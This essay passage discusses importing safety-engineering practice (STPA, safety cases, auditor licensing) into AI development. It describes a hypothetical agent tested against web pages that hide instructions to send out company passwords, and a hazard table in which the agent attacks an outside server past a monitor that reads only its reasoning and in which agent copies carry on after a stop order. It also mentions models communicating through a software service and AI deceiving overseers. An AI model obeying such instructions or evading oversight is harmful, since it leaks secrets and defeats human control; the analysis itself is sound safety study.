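Safety cases can also fail badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The experienced aerospace engineers who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the document largely as paperwork. Leveson has long warned that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is, and she would rather they looked for ways it could be dangerous.

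### One AI agent, two kinds of test

Suppose a company wants its staff to use an agent that fixes bugs and can read web pages, install software and run programs. A standard evaluation would test the agent on 1,000 tasks in which a web page contains a hidden instruction, such as to send the company's passwords to a stranger. The result is the share of tasks in which the agent obeys the hidden instruction.

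If the agent obeys none of the 1,000 test pages, the researcher can put an upper limit on its true failure rate. The largest rate *p* reasonably compatible with that result satisfies (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.3 per cent. An agent that met 10,000 such pages a day could therefore obey up to 30 of them. This limit assumes that the test pages resemble the ones attackers will write, and that the agent behaves the same way when it can tell it is being tested.

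Someone using STPA would begin with the losses to avoid, such as damage to another organisation's computers or the theft of company secrets. She would then name the states that could lead to them, such as the agent sending commands to a computer whose owner has not agreed. Next she would draw the control structure, which shows who can give orders to whom and what information comes back. The agent controls its tools, monitoring software watches the agent, and an engineer on call can stop it. The manager who decides how many agents to run and how soon the work is due also belongs in the diagram.

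The analyst considers four ways each order in the diagram could be unsafe. These are some possible results for the engineer's order to stop the agent.

| Problem with the order | What happens | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The agent keeps attacking an outside server | The monitor reads the agent's written reasoning but not its network traffic |
| Giving it does harm | The agent stops halfway through moving a customer's database | Nobody designed a safe way to interrupt the job |
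| It comes too late | The agent works for hours after the first alert | The engineer has to find someone with permission to stop the job |
| It ends too soon | Copies of the agent on other machines carry on | The order reaches only the original program |

Each cause becomes a requirement that somebody can check. For the third row, the company might require that any on-call engineer be able to stop any job within a minute, and hold drills to test this.

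The evaluation would have missed every row, because it tests the agent and leaves out the people around it. OpenAI's September incident closely resembled the third row, since a person was investigating long before the job stopped. An example written after that incident has an unfair advantage, because the incident had already shown where to look.

STPA has the opposite weakness. The company can't use it to estimate whether the agent will obey a malicious page once in 100 times or once in a million, which matters when choosing between two models. The analyst can also leave something out of her diagram. In July OpenAI's models communicated through a service for fetching software components, which an analyst could easily have drawn as a harmless supplier. An evaluation that lets a capable model look for a way out may find a route that no person had thought of.

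Evaluations and STPA are useful together, since researchers can use the analysis to choose what to test and use surprising test results to correct the diagram. But a proper STPA diagram includes management decisions, such as the manager setting a deadline, which researchers' evaluations rarely cover. If the analyst reported to that manager, this part of the analysis would be the easiest to lose.

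### Do the methods transfer?

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe made an academic version of Robinson's argument before he did, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. To explain why a system or its safeguards failed, they had to look beyond the system's technical design to the organisation that deployed it and the people who used it. Dobbe developed the point in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which draws seven lessons for AI, mainly from Leveson's work.

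Much of the disagreement is about whether safety is a property of the model or of the whole system around it. If a model is going to deceive everyone who oversees it, only someone who understands its training can do much about that, and better on-call schedules for engineers won't help for long. If most harm comes from ordinary models in careless organisations, a safety engineer has more to offer. Experts also tend to recommend what they know. Dobbe trained in control engineering, and the original *Concrete Problems*, written by machine learning researchers, focused on machine learning problems.

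The case against borrowing older engineering methods is strongest on specifications. In *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI*, Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, recalls working as a physicist at a firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor for a probe into the sun's corona. They knew exactly what each part had to do, such as report a measurement every so many milliseconds with no more than a certain amount of noise. By contrast, an AI that could found and run a company as Jeff Bezos did would be valuable precisely because nobody can write down in advance what it should do. Nobody could have given Bezos a specification in 1994 that included a cloud computing business, because nobody had invented one.

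Byrnes was replying to Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, who had urged people worried about extinction to write detailed specifications. Several readers partly agreed with Achiam. One pointed out that companies already write long documents on how a chatbot should handle medical questions or requests for weapons. Another recommended Leveson's methods because they require engineers to specify only the outcomes to avoid. Byrnes replied that "Don't break the law" specifies an outcome to avoid, but nobody understands a neural network well enough to show that it will follow that rule in a new situation.

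He also separates reliability from robustness. A car may work 99.99 per cent of the time on a warm indoor track and fail at once in cold rain. Language models can be very reliable at a task, but people still get them to break their rules. This is the problem of distributional shift from 2016, and more testing under the same conditions doesn't solve it.

Byrnes still thinks AI developers need safety engineering. The corona sensor had to work on the first attempt, and the first AI capable of seizing power will have to as well. He regards the engineers' practices as the bare minimum for such a task but says he doesn't know how to apply them to AI. On his account, Robinson is right that AI needs these practices but too optimistic about who knows how to apply them.

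Learned systems also lack known failure rates. An engineer can estimate how often a pump breaks from thousands of similar pumps, but companies replace a model within months, and attackers choose the inputs most likely to break it. This is a serious problem for any method that multiplies failure rates, including the three-safeguard calculation above. It is less of a problem for STPA. Leveson developed that method partly because failure rates had never worked well for ordinary software, which doesn't wear out as pumps do.

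The third objection is that AI designs keep changing. An aircraft maker gets approval for a particular design and has to justify later changes, while an AI company may retrain a model several times during a single safety review. That is true, but the company chooses the pace, and Robinson's complaint was largely about that choice. A reader of Byrnes's essay who had worked on large cloud systems explained why firms would resist slowing down. He wrote that beyond about 99.9 per cent reliability, each improvement costs far more money than the last and also means fewer features and slower changes.

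*From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), by Shalaleh Rismani, Renee Shelby and colleagues, offers a little evidence from practitioners. The researchers asked 30 people in industry what they thought of using STPA and failure modes analysis on machine learning products. Interviewees thought the methods could give their risk assessments a useful structure, but expected them to be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. These were first reactions to a description of the methods. A proper test would give the same unreleased agent to a group of safety engineers and a group of machine learning researchers, and count how many of its later failures each group had predicted.

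### Plans for a profession

If AI companies do need people with particular knowledge, somebody has to decide who has it. New York City has not decided this for the people who audit automated hiring tools. A 2021 city law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use these tools to have them checked for bias every year by an independent auditor. The city's rules define independence, mainly as having no financial interest in the tool and no part in building it, but they require no qualification. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found published audits from only 18. Many employers may have decided that the law did not cover them, so the lack of a required qualification is probably not why so few audits appeared.

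Raji had proposed something stricter in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), written with Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho. The paper drew on auditing in other industries and recommended an oversight board that would accredit AI auditors and help them get access to the systems they examine. Access matters as much as accreditation, because even a very good auditor can learn little from a company's public statements. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI, launched AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI companies' safety and security practices but doesn't conduct them itself.

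The British government has the most developed plan for setting standards for people who measure and check AI systems, a service it calls AI assurance. In 2024 it estimated that 524 firms in the UK sold this service and employed about 12,500 people. Buyers had no good way to tell which firms were competent. The government's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, published in September 2025, proposed a consortium that would write a voluntary code of ethics and then a description of the skills an assurer needs. These could later be used to certify or register individuals. The roadmap also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

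The British plan puts the exam last, which is sensible while experts still disagree about what belongs in it. A certificate of general knowledge is easier to set up, as the International Association of Privacy Professionals has shown with its AI governance exam, but it gives nobody the authority to delay a launch. A voluntary code is similarly weak, because assurers who break it can keep working and can win contracts over those who follow it.

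### What a licence gave engineers

Civil engineering went further and made a licence compulsory. In March 1937 a gas leak blew up a school in New London, Texas, and killed about 300 people, mostly children. Texas passed a law that year to license engineers. To get a licence, an American engineer now typically needs an approved degree, four years of experience and passes in two exams. Cities usually refuse a permit for a large building unless a licensed engineer has put her seal on the plans.

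An engineer who seals a design is personally responsible for it. In 1981 two walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. Nobody had properly checked a change to the way the walkways hung from the ceiling, and Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers. If a client wants an engineer to approve a doubtful design, she can say that she would lose her living, and the client can't ask an office manager to sign instead. The trust and safety worker who told Ali and colleagues that he would in effect have to blow the whistle could not give that answer.

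Licences protect the public much less inside manufacturing companies. Most American states exempt engineers from licensing if they work on their employer's own products, as nearly everyone on a frontier laboratory's safety team does. In January 1986 engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued that it was too cold to launch *Challenger*. Their managers overruled them and approved the launch. No law required a licensed engineer's seal, so nobody outside the company was waiting for the engineers' signature.

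Software engineers could also get licensed, but few did. Texas began licensing them in 1998, but the following year the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, opposed the idea. It argued that nobody yet knew enough about building reliable software for a licence to mean much, and that licences would falsely reassure the public. A national exam opened in 2013 and closed in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Few employers or laws required the licence, so few programmers had a reason to take the exam. One of Byrnes's readers still thinks software will never be highly reliable until programmers accept the kind of regulation that doctors and lawyers do.

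An AI safety licence introduced now would probably fail as the software licence did, unless a regulator required a licensed person to sign each safety report. AI companies in 2026 faced far more legal pressure than programmers did in 1999, so the software precedent isn't decisive. But the society's argument about immature knowledge applies to AI at least as well as it did to software.

### Independence and outsiders

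Some of the independence people hope to get from licensing auditors may come from how the auditors are paid. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories hired and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment with 473 factories, a randomly chosen group had auditors assigned to them instead. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, and their readings were checked by a second measurement. They were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The auditors in both groups came from the same licensed profession.

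Pollution is easier to measure than the safety of a frontier model. A second team can also check a pollution audit by taking another sample from the chimney, but it can't check an AI audit that way. Still, the pollution result suggests that a regulator should change who chooses and pays the auditors before it spends years on an exam. OpenAI, for example, invited the outside organisations that examined it in November 2026.

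A compulsory qualification could also exclude people who do useful safety work. Neither Eliezer Yudkowsky nor Chris Olah had a degree. ProPublica's reporters were not statisticians by profession when they examined the courts' risk scores, and Robinson could not have passed a test in either machine learning or reactor safety. A 2015 White House review of licensing across the American economy found that most studies showed no improvement in quality, while licences raised prices and kept people out. But the review covered jobs ranging from hairdressing to medicine, and evidence from jobs where mistakes do little harm is a poor guide to licensing people who write safety cases.

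The exam's content would also determine which risks counted. Machine learning researchers would probably ask candidates to evaluate a model, and safety engineers would ask for a hazard analysis. Someone who studies how a welfare office uses a risk score might fail both. In Abbott's terms, whoever wrote the exam would win much of the jurisdiction, and the other side would have to requalify in its rival's subject.

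Governments could avoid most of this by requiring a qualified person to sign the safety case for a frontier model and leaving the rest of the work open to anyone. Researchers, journalists and self-taught programmers could go on looking for faults, just as anyone may study a disease or report a dangerous drug, although only certain people may prescribe drugs. The law could protect the signer from dismissal if she refused to sign. She would need a machine learning researcher to explain the model and a safety engineer to question the controls, since hardly anybody yet knows both subjects well. The law would also have to give outsiders a way to send her their findings before she signed.
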